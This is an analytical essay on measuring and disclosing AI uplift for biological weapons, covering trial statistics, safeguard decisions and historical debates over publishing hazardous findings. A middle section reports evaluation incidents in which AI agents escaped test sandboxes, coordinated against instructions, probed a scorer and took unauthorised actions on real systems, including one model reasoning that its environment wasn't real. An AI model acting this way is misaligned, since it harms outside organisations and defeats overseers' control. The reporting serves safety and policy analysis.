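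That is fairly good evidence that few people asked openly for help with a weapon, but weaker evidence about people who asked ordinary-looking questions, since the search covered what people wrote and relied on one model to flag problems. Nobody seems to have tested how many harmful conversations that model would miss. Anthropic could have estimated this by mixing in conversations that experts had already judged dangerous.

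The company also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar gaps existed, and Mowshowitz thinks this is the right worry. He suggests that people who get past the classifiers may well do so by finding a route where the classifiers don't run. In an earlier case, a few contractors obtained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

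In February 2026, while the filters were still off for contractors, Anthropic published a risk assessment that rated the risk from its models "very low". The assessment did not consider the contractor platforms. In August the company changed the rating to "low". The missing filters had little effect on what any evaluation measured, but Anthropic had judged the danger of its models while assuming filters that did not apply to tens of thousands of people.

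### When the model leaves the test

A model being tested for hacking ability can cause harm without help from a person. OpenAI was running such a test in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the classifiers that normally block risky cyber activity to estimate the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in a service inside the test environment and used it to get out.

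OpenAI then invited outsiders to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to work alone had exchanged messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI to read them.

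OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Many had impossible tasks because the software couldn't be exploited in the required way. These agents had already worked out the hidden text by a shortcut, but in their written reasoning they predicted that the scorer would reject it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for shortcuts, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

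Faulty test questions were part of the cause of the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. An impossible question can lead a persistent agent with few restrictions to keep trying things that nobody intended, though researchers usually treat such questions as a nuisance that lowers the score a little.

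Some of the missing safeguards would have interfered with the measurement. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same benchmark. Leaving these safeguards on would have been safer but might have hidden what an attacker could get from the model without them.

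Monitoring is different because a program that only watches a model doesn't change what the model can do. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning but had not used them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is somewhat flattering, since the company improved the monitors after studying the incident. People had also missed simpler warnings. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how serious this was. They fixed some flaws and restarted the tests.

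OpenAI now requires this monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff should pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company also paused some training and accepted slower research while it isolated its tests more strongly.

Its disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In a blog post quoting the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that the incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, and calls them "less impressive" than OpenAI's.

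Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. A simulated target, the cyber equivalent of a stand-in task, is harmless only if someone has checked that the simulation is cut off from real systems. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. He also quoted the company's account that one model recognised its action would be an attack if the environment were real, then persuaded itself that the environment wasn't real.

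A model tested without internet access may seem less capable than it is, because a real attacker's model could look up documentation and download tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in one test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Copies of websites and software archives inside a closed network would recover some of the realism with less danger, but someone has to build them and keep them current.

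### Legal exposure and classified knowledge

These incidents make it harder for developers to argue that nobody could have foreseen the next one. In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry-wide pattern, but considers the risk "no longer hypothetical". In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If courts accept that argument, a developer that tests an agent without effective monitoring will be in a weaker legal position than OpenAI was in July.

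Criminal law is probably a smaller worry for well-run biological studies. The US biological weapons law covers agents that people make or hold for use as weapons, and it allows genuine research and other peaceful purposes. A trial with harmless materials is far from that offence, and a written plan contains no agent. Researchers may still face export controls, which can restrict sharing certain technical information with foreign citizens even inside the United States, so they have reason to get legal advice before recruiting participants or graders from several countries.

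Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a legal limit on testing. The US government treats information about their design as classified from the moment it exists, even if the person who produced it never saw a government secret. A company that asked students to design a bomb could end up holding classified material if one of them did well. It would also need graders who know the right answers, and most people who know them have sworn not to discuss them.

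Amazon's trial avoided this problem by using a smuggling scenario. Gupta and colleagues argue that smuggling is the main route to worry about and that introductory courses teach little about weapon design.

Government specialists can test whether a model helps with weapon design. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has evaluated Anthropic's models since 2024. Anthropic says the agency gives it only high-level measures and guidance. Testers with security clearance can ask realistic questions and recognise a correct answer, so their tests should be more valid than any a company could run alone. But the company may not learn which answer was the problem, which makes the model harder to fix. The public also has to trust both the agency and the company.

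### Whether some studies should not happen

Nobody seriously proposes letting participants carry out a real attack plan, but people disagree about studies that create dangerous knowledge or widen access to a dangerous model.

The argument for running these trials is that developers have to decide on safeguards either way. Without evidence, they may release a model that gives attackers real help, or block thousands of scientists from using one that doesn't. A trial with harmless tasks also seems to add little danger, because its participants learn skills that universities teach to far more people every year, and attackers can experiment with the available models whether or not researchers do.

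The opposing argument is that some results can't be undone. A novice who learns to grow cells has gained an ordinary skill, but a team that uses a model to invent a new kind of weapon has created the threat it was worried about, so a more successful study does more harm. Secrecy reduces this danger, but the 2026 incidents suggest that companies can overlook serious failures of their own controls for months.

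Whether a study is justified depends largely on what the developer would do with the result. A study is hard to justify if the developer already intends to apply its strongest safeguards whatever the study finds, because a dangerous result would change little. The study matters more if a reassuring result would lead the developer to relax those safeguards, but then it has to be good enough to support that decision. A study in which a handful of experts fail to get a new weapon idea from a model in a few sessions would not be good enough.

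This is a reason to continue trials of ordinary laboratory skills and to delay tests of unrestricted hacking agents until someone has checked both the isolation and the monitoring. The hardest decision is whether to test for novel biological threats. OpenAI's exercise involved only two experts, kept the details secret, and found a weakness in the model. If the model had done well, both experts would have come away with knowledge that OpenAI could not publish or take back.

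## From an uncertain result to a judgement of risk

The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant difference between novices with AI models and novices with only the internet. A developer choosing safeguards needs to know how likely the models are to help attackers by an amount that matters, which this result alone doesn't establish. A study can find no significant difference because the models don't help, or because it was too small to show that they do.

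### How far a null result should move a belief

Suppose that before the trial an evaluator believes the models either double a novice's odds of completing the core tasks or have no effect, and gives each possibility a 50% probability. If the models do double the odds, a trial with the 36% power that Hong and Kleinman calculated for theirs has a 64% chance of missing the effect. If the models have no effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate has a 95% chance of finding nothing.

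If 200 such trials were run, 100 with models that double the odds and 100 with models that have no effect, an average of 64 trials of the helpful models and 95 of the useless ones would find no significant effect. Helpful models would account for 64 of the 159 null results, or 40%. The evaluator's belief in a doubling should therefore fall from 50% to about 40%, which is a small change for such a large and expensive trial.

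If *b* is the belief before the trial, the general formula is

belief after a null result = *b* × (1 − power) ÷ [*b* × (1 − power) + (1 − *b*) × 0.95].

The table applies it to evaluators who start with different beliefs.

| Effect in question | Power | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling of the odds | 36% | 14% | 40% | 73% |
| Tripling of the odds | 73% | 7% | 22% | 53% |
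| Any effect the trial had 90% power to detect | 90% | 3% | 10% | 30% |

Two evaluators who disagreed before the trial about how likely a doubling was would still disagree almost as much afterwards. A tripling is easier to detect, so they would learn more from not seeing one.

A fuller calculation would spread the evaluator's belief over the whole range of possible effects, because real models might raise the odds of success by a third, quadruple them or make novices slightly worse. It would also distinguish between null results, because a positive result that just misses statistical significance is better evidence of uplift than a result that leans the other way. In 2025, four people with models completed the core tasks, as did five people without them. That split lowers a 50% belief that models double the odds to about 30%, and a 50% belief that they triple the odds to about 14%. However,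 people with models did better on 21 of the 22 steps within the tasks, which should raise the evaluator's belief that the models helped at least somewhat. Any figure the evaluator reaches applies only to novices who used the models of mid-2025 for eight weeks.

A developer that wants to claim uplift is small needs a confidence interval that excludes large values. In the 2025 trial, the interval's upper limit was a gain of 6.9 percentage points. If a developer counts gains of ten points or more as material, as Amazon did, the trial is good evidence that novices got no material uplift on the main measure. If the threshold is five points, the trial does not rule out material uplift.

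### Acting when danger is shown, or until it is ruled out

How much the remaining doubt matters depends on what is at stake. Safeguards are worth having if

belief that the danger is real × harm the safeguards would prevent > cost of the safeguards.

Adding safeguards is justified if the harm they prevent is more than twice their cost with a 50% belief, or more than 2.5 times their cost with a 40% belief. So the null result on a doubling should change the decision only if the harm prevented is between 2 and 2.5 times the cost. For a catastrophe, the ratio could easily be in the hundreds, even after allowing for how few people would attempt an attack, and the trial should make no difference to whether the developer adds safeguards.

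Companies rarely do this arithmetic, because nobody has good estimates of the harm. They tend to follow simpler rules, which differ in who has to prove what.

A developer could add safeguards only when a study has shown danger, which would spare honest users pointless restrictions. But a developer that followed this rule with a trial like the one in 2025 would miss a real doubling 64% of the time. The rule also rewards weak studies, since a trial with ten participants will rarely show danger.

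A developer could instead add safeguards and keep them until a study rules out danger. A weak study would then leave the safeguards in place, which gives the developer a reason to run better studies. But no study can rule out every possible effect, so the safeguards may never be lifted unless the developer says in advance how small an effect must be to be acceptable.

Anthropic took the more cautious approach in 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 and called this "a precautionary decision". It did so again in June 2026 with stronger restrictions on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. When a classifier detects certain topics in biology, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company tuned the new safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes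 catch harmless requests. They affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes users who never ask about biology, so biologists were presumably affected much more often.

Two months later, the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If most of the removed blocks had been mistakes, the precaution had turned away a lot of legitimate research. But the company could correct that with an update, whereas no update could have undone an attack that followed an unrestricted release.

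### The decisions on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

For CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons, Anthropic wrote that it would classify Mythos 5 as having the ability "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". It also called the treatment of Mythos 5.1 conservative.

Anthropic says that if it already has adequate protections, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is a sensible use of time, but a side effect of this approach is that the public learns less about how much these models help novices. Anthropic also plans to retire one of its three automated tests for CB-1, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work.

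The decision on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, was closer. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 "near the border" and set out the evidence on both sides.

The strongest sign that the model might have crossed it came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the six teams included a plant disease specialist, but two of the other three outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

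Anthropic thought this suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. However, every team had the model, so nobody knows how large that advantage would have been without it. There were also only six teams, and if all six had been equally good, teams without a specialist would still have taken the top two places one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three others, although the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists.

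The evidence on the other side came mostly from experts' descriptions of how the models failed. Mythos 5 recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It tended to accept a user's framing and sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. In one exercise, five three-person teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Mythos 5.1 had similar weaknesses, and it sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers it cited.

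Judging a model to be below the threshold on these grounds means relying on what it failed to do, and testers can easily mistake poor elicitation for inability. Anthropic expected that better prompts and software would fix some of Mythos 5's faults, such as invented citations. It found that Mythos 5.1's lack of new ideas remained even after persistent effort, which makes inability the likelier explanation. But the red-teamers had used a version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspected that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the final model's. It said this modestly reduced its confidence.

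Outside reviewers agreed in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2, but they criticised the evidence. They thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part in the human evaluations, with only three rating the model's help with chemical weapons. They also suspected that a tight limit on computing power had held the model back in the RNA design test. They asked Anthropic to recruit more experts and to show how the model's score changes with more computing power.

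Of these criticisms, the small number of experts seems more serious. Mythos 5.1 already matched the best human participants on the RNA test, so a larger budget would only have raised an already high score. The decision depended on the experts, and none of the three chemists rated the model as equal to a world-leading specialist. But with a sample of three, as many as 63% of similar experts might have done so at the usual 95% confidence level. The reviewers also had only the published evidence, so their agreement shows that Anthropic's conclusion is a reasonable reading of that evidence, but it is not an independent check of the model.

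*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post, points out that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 even though it had placed the model below CB-2, so developers are making decisions before a model clearly crosses a threshold. The post proposes keeping thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how much a model reduces the bottlenecks in building a weapon. A developer would then have to say in advance how it should respond to a partly worrying result. It would also need measurements precise enough to distinguish one level from the next, which panels of three experts can't provide.

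The same problem affects comparisons between successive models. Anthropic used larger groups for Mythos 5.2, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, and again found a modest improvement. Mowshowitz accepted the verdict but expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses. He is not convinced that this method of testing will provide a warning before that happens.

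### Trials that take months and releases that take weeks

Larger studies would reduce the uncertainty but would finish too late for most releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, 12 weeks after Mythos 5. Three weeks later it released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, and on 9 November it released Mythos 5.2. An eight-week trial that began the day Mythos 5.1 came out would have ended in late October, after the release of Opus 5.5 and two weeks before Mythos 5.2, and researchers would still have had to analyse the results.

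Four new frontier models launched while the 2025 trial was under way. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, proposes in his account for METR that large trials take place about twice a year, separately from any company's release schedule, and that each test several models. Between trials, developers would rely on benchmarks that the trials had helped to validate, much as Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. If policymakers needed constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting new participants as new models came out.

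Developers would therefore release some models before testing them in a trial. Righetti accepts this only if they can meaningfully reverse their decisions. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse in that time is unlikely. He says the argument fails if the stakes between trials are too high or the wait for the next trial is too long.

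The wait for a result could be about eight months. If a model came out just after one trial had started, the next trial would start nearly six months later and take another two months. By the time it finished, the developer would probably have replaced the model. The trial would still provide evidence about the developer's newer models, but its result would come too late to prevent misuse of the old one, and tightening safeguards wouldn't take back what an attacker had already learned.

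For models that people can download, the argument fails altogether. Once thousands of people have copies of the weights, the developer can't recall them or add a filter to them. If a trial found large uplift six months later, the developer could only withhold the weights of its next model. Developers of such models therefore need stronger evidence before release than companies that keep control of theirs. They could first offer the model only through their own servers, and publish the weights after a trial has tested it. The delay would be a sacrifice for a company whose users want the weights immediately, and the model might be out of date by the time they got them.

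Righetti also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. The classifiers that block help with weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for proof would have to delay its model or release it without them. He expects that using safeguards early will help developers reduce false positives, and the rapid loosening of Fable 5's biology blocks fits that prediction. Companies would still need to decide beforehand which trial results would make the safeguards mandatory.

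### What misuse reports can add

Trials and red-teaming measure what people could do with a model, not whether anyone with a dangerous project would use one. Developers have some evidence on this because they can see what happens on their own platforms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published such evidence before.

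Two of the cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous, one involved how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and two involved toxins. The users had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some had disguised the purpose of their work. This shows that they meant to avoid controls, but Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The same research might lead to a vaccine or a painkiller.

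These cases have no comparison group, so nobody can observe what the scientists would have achieved without AI. In one case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Without AI, an experienced scientist might have needed weeks, or might have adapted an old application in two days. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic estimated that the help was mainly clerical. That estimate is plausible given what those models can do, but Anthropic was assessing its own product.

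Even where AI clearly helped, Claude may have added little. The developers of one platform arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. AI could have given that platform's users a large uplift, with almost none of it depending on Claude.

The cases can't provide a rate of misuse either. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, and they leave out anyone who hid their work well enough to avoid detection. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

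An evaluator can treat these cases like a trial result and ask how likely they would be if the models gave no uplift towards a weapon. They would be quite likely, because scientists in every field use chatbots to write applications and analyse data, so the cases should change the evaluator's estimate of uplift only slightly. They should have more effect on estimates of who uses the models and how well the safeguards work. The researcher with the two weak models used them because classifiers blocked such work on stronger ones. The classifiers let most of the toxin research through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons.

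The people in these cases were trained scientists, several of them with state support. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Of these experts, 70% thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The question combined the present with a forecast, so the result doesn't show how many think AI raises the risk today. Anthropic may find it easier to recognise a state laboratory than a lone novice, so the five cases don't show that the experts are worried about the wrong people. But the cases do suggest that trials with novices leave out people who are already using the models for sensitive work.

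Researchers could make the missing comparison by giving trained biologists harmless versions of the same work, such as drafting a grant application or planning an experiment on an ordinary laboratory organism. If a randomly chosen half of the biologists used the model, the difference between the two groups in speed and quality would show how much help the scientists in these cases might have received.

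## Whether publishing can cause harm: the arguments and earlier cases

Once a developer has judged how dangerous a model is, it has to decide how much of its evidence to publish. Publishing has clear benefits, but it could plausibly help an attacker. There is little evidence that it has done so, partly because such help would be very hard to observe. The debate therefore relies heavily on general arguments and a few earlier cases from biology, chemistry and AI.

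### How a report could help an attacker

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) sorts hazards partly by what passes from writer to reader. Specific details, such as a blueprint for a bomb, create a data hazard. A general idea creates an idea hazard if a capable reader can work out the details. Drawing attention to something already public creates an attention hazard. Bostrom treats an attention hazard as one kind of information hazard, although people who write about AI often list the two separately.

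The table applies these terms to reports on uplift.

| What the report gives away | Type of hazard | Does cutting technical detail remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A method, such as correct advice on a difficult step | Data | Mostly |
| Which of several approaches worked | Idea | Only in part |
| Which model helps most or refuses least | Attention, or data if nobody knew | No |
| The thought that such an attack is possible | Idea if new, attention if already public | No |

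Bostrom argues that an attacker faces a vast search for the best way to do harm, and that other people's warnings can shorten it. Suppose there are 20 approaches, only one of which works, and an attacker can try only two. The chance of trying the right one is 10%. If the attacker learns from a report that the working approach is among a particular four, the chance rises to 50%, even though the report contains no technical detail.

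Naming a model can also shorten an attacker's search. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators not to draw undue attention to models that are especially good at producing harmful information and lack adequate safeguards, but it would name a model that is already publicly available so that outside security experts can help reduce the danger. That makes sense if the developer can still add safeguards. The developer of a downloadable model can't, and attackers can learn from the report which model to get.

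How much a lead helps depends on who reads it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, researchers can share an easily discovered idea widely, because those attackers probably have it already. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them may never think of even an easy idea on their own. The same finding could therefore be safe to publish if the main threat is a state laboratory but unsafe if it is a large number of novices.

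### What publication buys

Publication lets other people find mistakes, including mistakes about how dangerous something is. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They got permission to publish without the genetic sequence, because no antitoxin was available. Lewis and colleagues explain that when other laboratories received samples of the bacteria, they got results that contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Secrecy had limited the number of groups that could check the claim or work on a treatment.

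Sharing samples with a few laboratories was enough for the correction, so the researchers did not have to give the sequence to everyone. Something similar happened when a second team reanalysed the records of the 2025 laboratory trial. But outsiders can catch some errors only if a company publishes its numbers. Ho and Berg were able to question whether any model could reach Anthropic's upper threshold because Anthropic had disclosed the threshold and the internet group's score.

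Publication can also prevent accidents. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had unexpectedly made a mouse virus that killed vaccinated mice. The Australian government favoured publication largely because another group might otherwise do something similar without realising the danger. Some experts thought the paper also helped defenders by showing that they could not rely on a vaccine alone, while others thought it only endangered people.

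Secrecy also has risks. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example of how censorship can backfire is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it.

These benefits depend on different parts of a report. A researcher who wants to replicate a study needs its methods, while a legislator mainly needs the conclusion and some reason to trust it. An argument for publishing either the methods or the conclusion does not automatically apply to both.

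### Christiano's case for openness

Paul Christiano, who founded the research group whose evaluation team later became METR, made a general case for openness in 2023. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argues for sharing test results, the tasks used, descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses, and some details of how evaluators built agents from the models. His main reason is that underestimating AI is dangerous. Developers who underestimate a model may spend too little on security or wrongly conclude that their precautions are good enough, and governments are unlikely to act on abilities they don't know about.

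He is concerned that good results speed up AI progress by attracting investment, but he thinks this harm is smaller than it looks. He guesses that speeding up progress by one day now through better AI agents would slow it by about half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He also thinks a day of preparation is worth perhaps twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, so on these figures the loss and the gain cancel out. He makes a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities are five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

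The best reply is that this ratio concerns a different danger from the misuse that a report on uplift addresses. Christiano says in a footnote that he focuses mostly on the risk of AI systems taking control from people. For that risk, he sees an advantage in published results mainly informing people outside the field, since the people building AI already know what it can do. This is a drawback for misuse, because most potential attackers are also outside the field. In addition, no later delay offsets the time an attacker saves by learning which model to use.

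Researchers can also inform people without publishing. In their guide to the risks of sharing biological information, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that telling one key researcher can sometimes achieve almost all the benefit. A developer could likewise share a dangerous result only with the government and other developers.

Christiano's partial answer to this is that policy responds to clarity and consensus, and that it is hard to build a public consensus on private briefings. Secret evidence also can't help voters or journalists judge whether a company is behaving responsibly. The reply is therefore a strong argument against publishing methods and full transcripts, but a much weaker one against publishing the overall result. The two arguments are more evenly matched on whether to name a poorly guarded model.

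### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The best-documented case began with two experiments on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but did not spread readily from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice.

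Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this decision as unanimous. The journals held the papers back. In January, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

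In March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers, the board reversed itself. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further changes. The majority thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) quotes the editor of *Science* as saying the revised paper would make clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed ferrets that caught it from other ferrets.

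The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that it would soon help health officials, since natural viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory. All 18 members had read the manuscripts and questioned the researchers, but they still disagreed about whether the paper would help an attacker. A company deciding alone about its own results is unlikely to judge this risk more reliably.

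Redaction also had a practical problem, because health officials in countries with H5N1 might need the missing details and no workable system existed for sharing them with only some people. Both the majority and the minority on the board called for such a system. The journals eventually published the papers in May and June 2012, and Scientific American's *Deadly Pandemic Bird Flu Details Finally Are Made Public* notes that *Science* made Fouchier's freely available.

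Health officials did use the findings. *Use of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N1) Gain-Of-Function Studies* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2014), written entirely by influenza specialists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that when human cases rose sharply in Cambodia in 2013, researchers searching a public database noticed genetic changes that the ferret studies and similar work had linked to spread between mammals. The CDC sent three specialists to investigate. They found no sign that viruses with these changes had passed from person to person, but scientists prepared a candidate vaccine virus that would save at least a month if a vaccine were needed.

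This is evidence of a benefit, though it comes from people whose work depends on such research, and the jump in cases might have brought investigators to Cambodia anyway. It also doesn't show that the journals had to publish everything, because the CDC would have been on any list of trusted readers. The stronger argument for openness is that the people who first spot a worrying change may not be on such a list.

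Rules on dangerous research did not depend on publication in the same way. According to Epstein, the controversy revealed that the United States had no general policy for experiments that could create a pandemic virus. The government issued a broader policy on risky biological research in March 2012, before either paper appeared. Officials needed to know that the experiments had succeeded, and everyone following the dispute knew that by then.

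Publicity may itself have done harm. Lewis and colleagues argue that late attempts at secrecy can draw attention to hazardous work and show attackers which approaches experts fear most. Fouchier, however, argued that nobody planning an attack would choose something so difficult, and *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes him as saying that terrorists had options that were "much, much easier". That may well have been true in 2012, but it becomes a weaker reason for publishing as AI makes difficult laboratory work easier.

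### A drug-discovery program that proposed toxic molecules

The bird flu dispute was over details, but in a chemical case ten years later, the main hazard was the idea. Organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to discuss how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's scientists redirected their own software to look for toxic molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software proposed 40,000 in under six hours on a 2015 Mac, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules it predicted to be highly toxic.

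The scientists themselves chose not to narrow down the list or make any of the molecules. They withheld operational details from the commentary they published in 2022, and they briefed the White House science office. They also proposed restricting access to such software, for example by checking users' credentials.

Withholding the molecules reduced the data hazard but left the idea hazard, since the central message was that a program built to find medicines could search for poisons. It is unclear how much publishing this idea added to the risk. The company's scientists thought of the experiment soon after the invitation, so other specialists could presumably have done the same. But they considered it only after an invitation about misuse, which is weak evidence that drawing attention to a risk matters, even for experts.

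The finding may also have sounded more alarming than it was. The biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Scientific American that in weapons programmes, what seems possible in theory has repeatedly proved impossible in practice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, says that the work showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but not that the proposed molecules were toxic. An attacker who believed the headline might therefore have wasted a lot of time. But the researchers could hardly have shown that the danger was real without making something much more hazardous.

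### GPT-2 and the limits of delay

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing passages of text. It published a paper and released a small version of the model, but decided on its own to withhold the full model, the training data and the training code because it worried about fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

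Some researchers thought the original warning exaggerated the danger, and the lack of misuse in the following months seemed to support them. But few people had access to the full model for most of that time, so the lack of misuse could also mean that the precaution worked. The delay did give outside researchers time to study how people might misuse the model and how to detect text it generated.

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 model, two researchers from Brown University released their own version, which they had built from the published description for about $50,000 worth of computing. A developer that publishes its method but withholds the model gains roughly the time that a capable outsider needs to repeat the work.

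GPT-2 is an imperfect precedent for reports on uplift, because OpenAI withheld a tool rather than a finding about one, and the tool's most likely harms were fairly minor. A developer that releases dangerous information in stages has to be confident that any problems from one stage will show up before the next. That is plausible for spam but much less so for a rare biological attack.

### DNA screening and a third party that vets requests

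In October 2025, *Science* published a paper that used the kind of controlled access the NSABB had wanted in 2012. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. Researchers at Microsoft and partner organisations found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that some of this software missed. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins.

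The researchers told affected companies and government officials before publishing, and spent months helping to improve the software. After the update, the tools caught on average about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to still work. The paper described the problem and the fix. The researchers gave the sensitive data and some of the code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that checks who is asking for them and why.

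The arrangement separated two decisions that the bird flu dispute had combined. The journal could decide whether the finding deserved publication, and a specialised organisation could decide who needed the hazardous details. Readers got a warning and a description of the solution, and researchers who want to check the work can request the rest. Attackers learned that the screening had a weakness, but only after companies had fixed most of it. Security researchers try to arrange the same order of events when they find a flaw in software.

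One paper can't show how well this kind of vetting would work across many studies. The vetting organisation could be too slow for honest researchers or trust someone it shouldn't, and recipients might leak what they receive. The approach's success with screening software also depended on the software being repairable, and there is no equivalent repair for a downloadable model that turns out to help people make weapons.

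### Do warnings give attackers ideas?

The most frequently cited evidence for attention hazards is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, sent to a colleague on 15 April 1999. A journalist found it on a computer he bought in Kabul in 2001. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes al-Zawahiri as writing that his side noticed biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had often voiced fears about how easy such weapons were to make from common materials.

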